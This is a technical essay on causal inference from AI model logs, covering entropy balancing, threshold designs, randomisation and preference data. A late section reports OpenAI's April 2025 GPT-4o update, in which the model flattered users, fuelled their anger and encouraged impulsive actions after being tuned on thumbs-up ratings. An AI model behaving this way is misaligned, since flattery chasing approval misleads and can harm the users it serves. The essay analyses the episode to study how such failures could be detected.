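If an operator has deployed several deterministic models, their combined logs contain more variation than any single log. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura et al., 2022) describes an existing approach that treats a series of changing policies as one random policy.

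Suppose version 1 of a model sets reply length equal to task difficulty, both standardised, and version 2 makes every reply one standard deviation longer than version 1 would. Ratings again follow 0.2A − X plus noise. Tasks are 0.3 standard deviations harder by the time version 2 is deployed, so the average rating falls from 0 to −0.04, even though longer replies raise ratings. The original binary form of entropy balancing can reweight the version 2 records so that their average difficulty matches that of version 1. The average rating for version 2 is then 0.20, which is the correct effect of the extra length, and the effective sample size for version 2 falls by only 9%.

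An analyst could also pool both logs and balance difficulty against length directly. The version number must then stay out of the covariates, because difficulty and version together determine length exactly. Leaving it out is safe only if the version affects ratings through length alone, which is a strong assumption because a new version usually changes accuracy and tone as well. Ratings may also drift between the two periods, for example because users' standards change. A downward drift of 0.1 would make the estimate 0.10 instead of 0.20. Running both versions at the same time in an A/B test removes the drift but not the other differences between the versions.

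Variation between places raises similar problems. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, consider, for example, a hospital that wants to evaluate a new treatment policy when its own log is deterministic but other hospitals have treated similar patients differently. They split the average outcome of action a for a case x in domain k into two parts:

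q_k(x, a) = g(x, a) + h_k(x, a)

The first part is common to a group of similar domains, and the second is specific to each domain. Their estimator pools the group's logs and weights each record by the new policy's probability of the action, divided by a pooled probability that accounts for differences in the mix of cases. A regression model estimates the domain-specific part.

Every action the new policy might take must have been taken on similar cases in at least one domain in the group. For the estimate to be unbiased, the regression must also estimate the differences between the target domain and the others exactly. Natsubori and colleagues do not expect the regression to be exact in practice, and they give a formula for the bias that results when it isn't.

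In a test on KuaiRec with ten artificial domains of 100 records each, the estimator's bias stayed small even when the target domain's policy was deterministic for about 70% of users, while bias grew for weighting methods that used only the target domain's log. With one record per action in the target domain, the best competing method's mean squared error was 6.8 times the estimator's. But the domains differed only in their mix of users and their logging policies. A given user responded to a given video in the same way in every domain, so the experiment did not test whether the estimator works when responses differ between domains.

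Entropy balancing could supply the weights, which would remove the covariance between exposure and covariates in the pooled log and set the covariate means to those of the target domain. As with versions, this works only if the domain itself makes no difference given the covariates.

### Cases close to a threshold

Deterministic policies often have thresholds, and nearly identical cases on either side of one can receive different treatments. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, develop this idea for algorithms with many inputs, where the boundary between treatments may be too complicated to write down. They define an approximate propensity score, the average probability that the algorithm recommends treatment in a shrinking neighbourhood around a case. For a deterministic algorithm, the score is 0 or 1 away from the boundary and 1/2 on a smooth stretch of it.

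To approximate the score, the analyst draws random points near each case, runs the algorithm on them and records how often it recommends treatment. The analyst then keeps only the cases where this share is strictly between 0 and 1, and controls for the share in a regression. This requires being able to run the old model, but not locating the boundary.

The method assumes that average outcomes under each treatment change smoothly across the boundary. Narita and Yata prove that, under this assumption, the effect of the recommendation is identifiable where the score is strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that the effect is not identifiable for any wider region in which the algorithm always makes the same recommendation.

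Narita and Yata applied the method to US COVID-19 relief funding for hospitals, which the government allocated by a fixed eligibility rule. In an ordinary regression, each additional $1 million appeared to let a hospital take in 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. With the approximate propensity score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, and they concluded that the funding had little or no effect.

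Narita and colleagues extend the approach to several actions. If the log has a boundary between actions 1 and 2 and another between actions 2 and 3, adding the differences estimated at the two boundaries gives the difference between actions 1 and 3. This requires each difference to be the same for all cases. Otherwise, the estimate applies only to cases near the boundary, which may still be enough to evaluate a policy that moves the boundary slightly. Narita and colleagues used data from Mercari, an online marketplace whose deterministic model chose which customers got a coupon. They predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

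A continuous exposure can also have thresholds, as with the lender that charged base rates of 5%, 6% and 7% in three risk bands. Suppose 4.0% of applicants just below the first threshold default, and 4.8% of those just above it. Then one extra percentage point of interest raises defaults by 0.8 points for borderline applicants. With 5,000 applicants on each side, the standard error is 0.4 points, so even this effect would barely be distinguishable from zero.

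A smooth policy has no thresholds, but an operator who can't randomise could create some by rounding the model's output, for instance an interest rate to the nearest half percentage point. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, rounding the predictions was enough for a regression to recover the predictions' effect. They prove that discrete predictions identify this effect for every case if it adds to a smooth effect of the covariates. If the two effects interact, the predictions' effect is identifiable only near the thresholds.

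Entropy balancing can remove differences in age or income that may arise by chance between the groups just above and below the threshold. It can't balance the risk score itself, because the score determines which group a case belongs to. If balancing the other covariates requires very uneven weights, the groups were less similar than the comparison requires, perhaps because some applicants knew the threshold and adjusted their applications.

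### When the policy has a more complicated shape than the outcome

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give another condition under which a deterministic log is enough. The prediction's effect must be linear and add to the covariates' direct effect, and the policy must be more complex than any function that could describe that direct effect.

In the earlier example, reply length was the square of formality, A = X². Suppose ratings are 0.2A − X plus noise, which is the same in the log as 0.2X² − X plus noise. If the analyst knows that formality itself has only a straight-line effect, the X² term must come from length, and its coefficient gives the correct effect of 0.2. But if users also dislike both extremes of formality, so that ratings are 0.2A − X − X² plus noise, the same reasoning gives −0.8. The analyst can't tell from the log whether the straight-line assumption is right.

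Entropy balancing can implement this assumption with weights that balance length against X but not against X². With these weights, the slope is 0.2 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. Adding X² to the balanced terms would drop the assumption and make the problem infeasible.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider the condition plausible because modern models are often more complex than the relationships they describe. In one simulation, a neural network with three hidden units determined the covariates' direct effect. Including the prediction as an input improved forecasts of outcomes under a new predictor once the deployed predictor had more than three hidden units. However, developers train a predictor to match the outcome, so it may resemble the direct effect in shape. Any extra complexity may be only a small fitting error, leaving little variation for estimating the prediction's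 effect.

### Choosing how to randomise

Some systems already add randomness for other reasons. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention noise added to predictions to protect privacy. If the noise can take any value, it provides overlap for any new model. If the noise is bounded, the log can support conclusions only about new models whose predictions stay within those bounds.

An operator who randomises specifically to collect data must choose the probability of each action. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that uniform randomisation, in which every action is equally likely, minimises the worst-case error when the designer knows nothing about either the outcomes or the policy to evaluate later. When the designer knows more, uniform randomisation can require far more records than necessary. In one simulation there were 10,000 items, and the new policy would choose evenly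 among the ten best, so only one record in a thousand from a uniform log concerned an item that the new policy would show. A log that chose evenly among the ten items with the best predicted outcomes gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as the uniform log did from 100,000.

If the designer knows the new policy and each action's chance of success μ, the best logging probabilities for inverse-propensity weighting are proportional to

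π_new(a | x) · √μ(a, x)

Suppose one item succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new policy would show the first in 10% of cases. The policy used to collect the data should show the first item in 25% of cases. Estimating the new policy's value this way takes about a quarter fewer records than running the new policy itself, and the success rate during data collection is 30% instead of 18%. In practice, the success rates have to be estimated, and large errors can make this design worse than running the new policy. The paper therefore recommends shrinking the estimates towards their average for each kind of case.

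If the new policy is deterministic, the formula amounts to running that policy. This gives an accurate estimate of the policy's value but produces another deterministic log, which is unsuitable for testing for confounding because the test requires variation in the exposure among similar cases.

Modest random variation in reply length is enough to estimate the effect of slightly longer replies, so the model doesn't have to give anyone a 2,000-word answer to a quick question. Suppose an otherwise deterministic model adds normally distributed noise to the logarithm of its reply length. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10% of the length, the effective sample size for estimating the effect of replies 10% longer is 40% of the number of logged replies. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 80%.

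Entropy-balancing weights are still useful after reply lengths have been randomised, because they remove chance correlation between length and difficulty. Suppose 1,000 replies have fully random lengths, and ratings follow 0.2A − X plus noise with variance 1, where A is length and X is difficulty. The raw slope has a standard error of 0.045, and half of its variance comes from that chance correlation. Balancing difficulty reduces the standard error to about 0.032, as doubling the number of replies would. If nobody recorded which replies were randomised, rerunning the old model can identify them, since their lengths will differ from those it normally produces.

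### How many interventions are too few?

Randomisation can also show whether predictions affect outcomes at all. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test that can run before anyone trains or deploys a model. It randomly assigns one of two predictions to each case, then compares the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. Comparing groups formed by a classifier would not work, because a good classifier makes the groups as different as possible. Entropy balancing can't replace random assignment if the classifier is deterministic, but it can correct for chance differences between the randomised groups.

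If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If 10% of borrowers default after a favourable prediction and 12% after an unfavourable one, N is about 1,880. This figure is too low for a reliable test. The formula sets the typical test statistic equal to the significance threshold, so a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,840 borrowers per group. (The correction is an inference from the derivation.)

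Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of α₀ and α₁ that need more interventions than the budget allows. In their simulations, even 10,000 interventions per group were not enough to detect an effect when the two probabilities were nearly equal.

They also applied the test to records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Using all the data, the test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's section (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny. The test detected it in 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000.

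Discarding most of the records without clicks, so that half of the remaining records had a click, raised the detection rate at 1,000 records from 5% to 23%. This doesn't make the experiment smaller, because clicks are rare and the retailer still had to show many more items to collect them.

The test compares averages, so it can miss a prediction that helps some people and harms others equally. It also can't be run until outcomes are known, which may take years for loan defaults.

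Randomising can also harm the people involved. Showing random items, as Pinterest did for a small share of its traffic, makes recommendations worse for a while. Randomly telling doctors that a patient will not survive could lead them to give palliative care to someone whom treatment would have saved. Where full randomisation is unacceptable, an operator may still be able to randomise cases close to a threshold, where the model rates the options about equally. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend updating a model in small steps, because estimates become less reliable the more a new model differs from the old one.

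Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate where effects are subtle and interventions are costly or unethical, unless another method can detect the effects. An effect too small to detect can still matter when it applies to many people. By their formula, a test with 10,000 borrowers per group would miss a rise in the default rate from 10% to 10.85% about half the time. Among a million borrowers, that rise would mean 8,500 additional defaults.

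## Can the check be used on logs of language models?

Most language models sample their replies at random, so their logs may already contain the variation that the operator of a deterministic model has to create. An operator can run the same step-by-step check on reply length, which the earlier examples treated as a dose, or on a score for hedging or agreement with the user. The resulting curve is harder to interpret, because users respond to the whole text, not just to the feature being measured.

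### What a single score leaves out

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) uses the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. The instructor cannot estimate the effect of one exact description compared with another, because almost no description occurs twice. The estimate would also be of little use, since nobody wants every course to have the same description.

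Replacing the text with a score makes exposures comparable but creates hidden versions of each exposure level. Two 300-word replies to the same question can differ in accuracy, tone and completeness, so the rating a given user would give a 300-word reply is not one definite outcome. To rule out hidden versions, Wibisono and Wang require a numerical representation that differs for every text in the data. Neither length nor an agreement score meets that requirement.

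If the covariates are complete and there is overlap, the weighted curve still estimates something narrower: the average rating that would result if the operator kept drawing replies from the old model until one had the chosen length. This reading is an inference. Selecting long replies can affect ratings differently from asking for them. Suppose that, for tasks of equal difficulty, replies that are one standard deviation longer are also half a standard deviation more complete. Each standard deviation of completeness raises the rating by 0.6, and each standard deviation of length lowers it by 0.1. The weighted slope on length is then −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, the same as in the earlier example. But if a successor learned to write more words without adding content, its rating would fall by 0.1 for each standard deviation of added length.

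An analyst who wants the effect of length alone could try to hold the rest of the text fixed by using a learned representation of it as a covariate. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains why this can fail. If the exposure is whether a product review is positive, a representation of the whole review encodes words such as "loved" and "hated", which reveal the exposure, so overlap disappears. The paper derives a bound similar to the one by D'Amour and colleagues. The more accurately a classifier can predict the exposure from the representation, the fewer texts can have had a reasonable chance of either exposure.

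Their remedy is to delete the words that define the exposure before computing the representation. They prove that this preserves overlap if the remaining text contains no information about the exposure beyond what the true confounders contain. Deleting everything that predicts the exposure would also remove information about the confounders, because they predict it too. For hedging, an operator could delete words such as "perhaps" and "might". It is unclear what to delete for length, or for agreement that runs through a whole argument.

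Wibisono and Wang change the question instead. They give every text a score f(a, x) between ε and 1 − ε, such as the share of readers who would call it formal. Turning the feature "on" makes high-scoring texts more likely:

p_on(a | x) = f(a, x) · p(a | x) / E[f(A, X) | X = x]

Turning it "off" replaces f with 1 − f, and the effect is the difference between the two average outcomes. Like the tilt by Schindl and colleagues, this only reweights texts that the old policy could have produced. But other features may shift too. If formal replies tend to be longer, part of the measured effect of formality may come from length.

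### How much overlap does sampling provide?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can lead to different replies, and how much they differ depends on the feature.

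Replies to the same prompt vary a good deal in length. Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, drew ten replies to each prompt from 13 open models, using seven collections of prompts. The standard deviation of length among replies to the same prompt averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the collection. If length is roughly log-normal, the effective sample for estimating the effect of 10% longer replies would be about 16% of the log at the low end of that range and 95% at the high end. Some prompts will have much less variation than these averages. In some of the longest replies, the model repeated itself or became incoherent, so the very long answers to simple questions in a log may all be broken.

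Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 replies to each. Random sampling accounted for 34% of the variance in the number of ideas and 11% of the variance in their originality. Much of the rest came from differences between models, which don't matter to an operator with only one. Excluding them raises the shares to about 69% and 18%, which by the earlier formula are also the effective sample sizes after balancing the prompt. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the ten prompts all described the same task and real requests differ far more.

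The meaning of a reply varies less. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) drew 50 replies per prompt from each of 38 models. The average distance between replies to the same prompt was 0.197, on a scale where 0 means that the vectors representing the replies' meanings point in the same direction and 1 means that the replies are unrelated. Repeated replies stayed close in meaning for every model.

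A model's yes-or-no decisions can be almost fixed for a given prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds to see whether a model's decision to refuse changed. At temperature 1, it changed for 12–24% of prompts, depending on the model. Five identical decisions do not prove that the other decision is impossible, since a model that refuses 10% of the time would still comply five times in a row in 59% of cases. But most of the visible overlap between refusing and complying came from a minority of borderline requests, so a log like this could support conclusions about refusal only for requests of that kind.

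Raising the temperature may not help much. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the diversity of meanings was 62% lower in a model fine-tuned to reason step by step than in its base model, which had only learned to predict text. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced diversity by only 11%, although the experimenters also loosened another sampling limit, which may have hidden part of the effect. An operator who wants to study agreement or refusal may have to vary the model's instructions at random instead.

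### Preference data as a causal problem

Companies often train language models on people's choices between two replies. They first fit a reward model, which predicts the choices, and then train the language model to write replies that earn a high reward. The usual reward model assumes that

P(first reply preferred) = σ(reward of first reply − reward of second reply)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

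Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal problem. The exposure is the prompt together with both replies, and the outcome is the choice. Reading the log causally then requires three assumptions:

- The recorded choice is the one this person would make whenever shown this prompt and these replies.
- The people who see one set of texts do not differ systematically in their preferences from the people who see another.
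- Every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of occurring.

No dataset of texts comes close to meeting the third assumption in practice, so two others replace it. The first is that a limited set of latent features, such as truthfulness or conciseness, contains everything about the texts that affects the reward. The second, latent positivity, is that every combination of these features can occur. The log then has to contain replies with the same features as a new reply, but not the same text. Latent positivity is weaker than overlap between exact texts but still hard to meet. For example, complete answers are rarely concise, and questions about work rarely get informal replies.

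Their first experiment measured what happens when two good qualities nearly always occur together. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They constructed the choices themselves, from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. The reward models received only the texts and choices. In the shifted test set, one reply in each pair was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

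| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points on similar data but by almost seven on the shifted pairs, so a test on similar data would barely have detected the problem. The shifted pairs were harder in any case, since accuracy on them was 4.8 points lower even without correlation. The rest of the gap arises because only pairs in which the two qualities conflict show their relative importance, and such pairs become rarer as the correlation ρ rises. For normally distributed scores, their share is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% when ρ is zero and 14% when it is 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation was 0.63.

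Entropy-balancing weights could remove this correlation if the operator had scores for both qualities. At a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula gives an effective sample of about 2,850 from the 15,000 training pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not try weighting, so it is unknown whether weighting would restore the lost accuracy.

Their second experiment studied people with different aims, using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The helpfulness group mostly asked for assistance, while the harmlessness group tried to provoke bad behaviour. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how a labeller concerned with harmlessness would judge replies to an ordinary request for help. With these labels, they could control how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's aim.

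They trained three reward models, all of which used the labeller's aim. The basic model took it as an extra input. The second used a shared representation of the text with a separate output for each aim. The third also had a training penalty that applied when the aim could be predicted from that representation.

| Prompt type matches aim | Basic, mismatched cases | Two outputs, mismatched | With penalty, mismatched | With penalty, matched |
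|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When aim and prompt type coincided completely, every model scored below 55% on mismatched cases, not far above guessing, while accuracy on matched cases stayed just as high. The penalty helped whenever there was some overlap, but not when there was none. Weighting would have the same limitation, since it needs some mismatched cases to give more weight to. If 90% of cases match, giving each mismatched case nine times the weight of a matched one balances the data but reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the original.

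### Confounding by what users want

The reward models in that experiment were given each labeller's aim, but a deployment log seldom records what a user wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and get replies full of jargon, which they like. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of the users asking about a medical topic are experts, and that experts get a technical reply 80% of the time and other users get one 10% of the time.

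| | Satisfied with technical reply | Satisfied with plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 60% |
| Other users | 40% | 70% |

In the log, users are satisfied with 73% of technical replies and 69% of plain ones. If everyone got technical replies, 50% would be satisfied, compared with 68% if everyone got plain ones. A successor trained on the log without knowing who was an expert would wrongly learn to prefer technical replies. If the log records only the topic, which is the same for everyone here, the covariates are already balanced, so the check finds no gap.

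Adding recorded covariates helps only as far as they reveal expertise. But the model had no direct access to expertise either, and its replies could depend only on what the user wrote and anything else in its input, such as stored information about the user. Given that input, the random draws that produce the reply cannot depend on the user's unstated wishes. An operator who can still rerun the old model can therefore weight by its probability of giving a technical reply to each logged input. In the example, if every expert's prompt had an 80% chance of a technical reply and every other prompt a 10% chance, this would recover the true figures of 50% and 68%. If the 80% instead meant that four fifths of experts used specialist terms and always got technical replies, there would be no overlap for those prompts.

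This solution works only for replies to prompts that users wrote themselves. A reward model may also have to predict how people would judge replies to other people's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore count the prompt as part of the exposure, and randomness in the reply does not randomise the prompt. They recommend assigning prompts at random, asking people to explain their choices, and showing pairs of replies that differ in one feature.

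Users can also influence the exposure directly by choosing a model. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate its summaries highly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show that two other sources are enough to compare models in this situation. A small experiment assigns models at random and so reveals r(x, m), the average rating of reply m to prompt x. Rerunning each model on stored prompts shows what it would have written. The value of model a for prompt x is then

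E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by running model a on x

This value can be identified without the log, but the log can make the estimate more precise. The researchers tested this on news article summaries written by 20 models, using ratings from other language models and artificially confounded logs of 2,000 records. They measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings, the shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. The confounding in this test seems to have been mild, because using the log alone also gave a shortfall of 0.0128.

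### Conversations

In a conversation, the user and the model react to each other. A confusing first reply may lead to a follow-up question, which gets a longer second reply. The follow-up is an effect of the first exposure and a confounder for the second, so balancing it as an ordinary covariate and leaving it out are both wrong. The study of adolescents in therapy had a similar problem.

A two-turn example with standardised variables shows the size of the errors. The length of the first reply is random, and each extra standard deviation reduces the user's confusion by 0.5. The second reply is longer when the user is more confused, with a correlation of 0.4. Satisfaction rises by 0.1 per standard deviation of either reply's length and falls by 0.6 per standard deviation of confusion. The full effect of a longer first reply is therefore 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

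| | Effect of first reply's length | Effect of second reply's length |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Regression that ignores confusion | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Regression that includes confusion | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sequential weights | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Ignoring confusion makes long second replies look harmful. Including it hides most of the benefit of the first reply, which works by preventing confusion. Sequential weights avoid both errors by handling one turn at a time:

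w = Πₜ p(aₜ | earlier replies) / p(aₜ | earlier replies, everything the user has written so far)

Here "earlier replies" means their values of the exposure, such as their lengths. In the weighted log, each reply still depends on the replies before it but no longer on the user's messages. An entropy-balancing version would work with what remains of reply length and confusion after accounting for earlier replies. At each turn it would remove the covariance between the two, while preserving how confusion depends on those replies. (This version is an inference, and the figures in the table are direct calculations.)

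At every turn, the log must contain everything that influenced both the reply and the eventual outcome, and every history must leave several exposure levels possible. The first requirement is realistic for a language model, because the model has no access to the user beyond its input. The second becomes harder to meet as the conversation continues, because the loss of information multiplies across turns. If the weights at different turns are independent and each turn alone leaves an effective sample size of 84% of the original, ten turns leave 17%. If satisfaction is known only for users who don't give up early, the weights also need a factor for the probability of staying.

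Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, study sequences of features within a text. The earlier part of a text may almost determine what comes next, so they estimate the effect of changing how likely a feature is at each point, without forcing it to be present or absent. They reanalysed an experiment in which Americans read randomly assembled arguments for supporting the Hong Kong protesters. The effect of mentioning an earlier US commitment to Hong Kong depended on where in the text the mention appeared. This setting is simpler than a conversation because readers answered only at the end and could not influence the later sentences.

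The theorem by Jin and Syrgkanis also covers only single replies. In a longer exchange, a user's hidden wishes influence what the model writes later. An operator can estimate the probabilities in the weights by rerunning the old model on the transcript up to any turn, but cannot find out how the user would have answered a different reply.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other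 changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also mentioned changes to memory and to the freshness of the data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI released the new model after offline evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

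An operator could have run the check on the earlier ratings, with agreement as the exposure and a thumbs-up as the outcome. The covariates would have needed to include what the system remembered about each user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), agreement was 16% to 45% higher in three models with a memory profile of the user, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. If users with long histories were more likely to get agreement and also rated more generously, the raw log would have overstated how much people like agreement, and the weights could have corrected that.

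The weights would not have corrected a real preference for agreement. Suppose every kind of user gives a thumbs-up to 90% of agreeable replies and 80% of replies that challenge them. The raw and weighted curves then both show a ten-point difference. The check correctly finds no confounding, and a successor trained on either version of the log learns to agree. The A/B test suggests that something like this happened, because random assignment removes confounding and users still seemed to like the update. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is a problem with the choice of outcome.

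The same weights might have been more useful if an operator had used them to estimate how agreement affects a different outcome, such as an expert's judgement of the advice or users' satisfaction a month later. If the estimated curve rose with agreement for thumbs-up ratings but fell for the other outcome, that would have been a warning. But someone would first have had to suspect that agreement was a problem and collect the second outcome. The check also cannot detect a change in how much each reward signal counts, because that change happens in training and isn't recorded in the old log.

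### Systems that train on their own output

Self-evolving systems go further than training on user ratings, because the current model helps produce or select the examples the next version learns from. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much uncertainty such loops create. One of its experiments used a small language model with a fast and a slow mode, and a router that learns which mode to use for each question. The router chose a mode independently for each of five attempts at a question, and was then retrained with the mode of the best attempt as the label.

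The router's choices affect the labels even though the questions and the two modes stay the same. If it picks the slow mode with 10% probability, all five attempts are fast in 59% of cases, so the fast mode wins however good the slow one is. Gao and colleagues kept the probability of each mode at 10% or more, so the log always had overlap. The probabilities were also known, so an operator of such a router would not need balancing weights to remove confounding, though weights might still add precision.

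Over repeated retraining, the router approached a stable point, where training on the data it generates no longer changes it. There it used the slow mode 53% of the time, up from 50%, and the average answer score, which included a small penalty for length, rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals computed after the first round contained the stable point in only 85% of simulations, because they were accurate for the result of one round of retraining, which differed from the stable point.

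Errors can also accumulate, because an error in one router changes the data for the next. This made almost no difference in the router experiment, where the feedback was weak. In a synthetic example with strong feedback, intervals that ignored earlier errors contained the correct value for their round in 89% of simulations, compared with 95% for intervals that accounted for them. The bootstrap in the check for confounding also ignores earlier errors, because it treats the old model as fixed. Its intervals apply to only one log, and an operator would need wider ones to predict the results of repeated retraining.

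An operator can measure the strength of the feedback by deliberately deploying slightly different versions of a model and comparing the data they generate. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, proposes deploying one extra model for each adjustable parameter. That is feasible for a router with a few parameters but not for a language model with billions. The operator of a language model could instead vary a single setting, such as the typical length of replies, and learn how the next round of training data responds to that setting alone.
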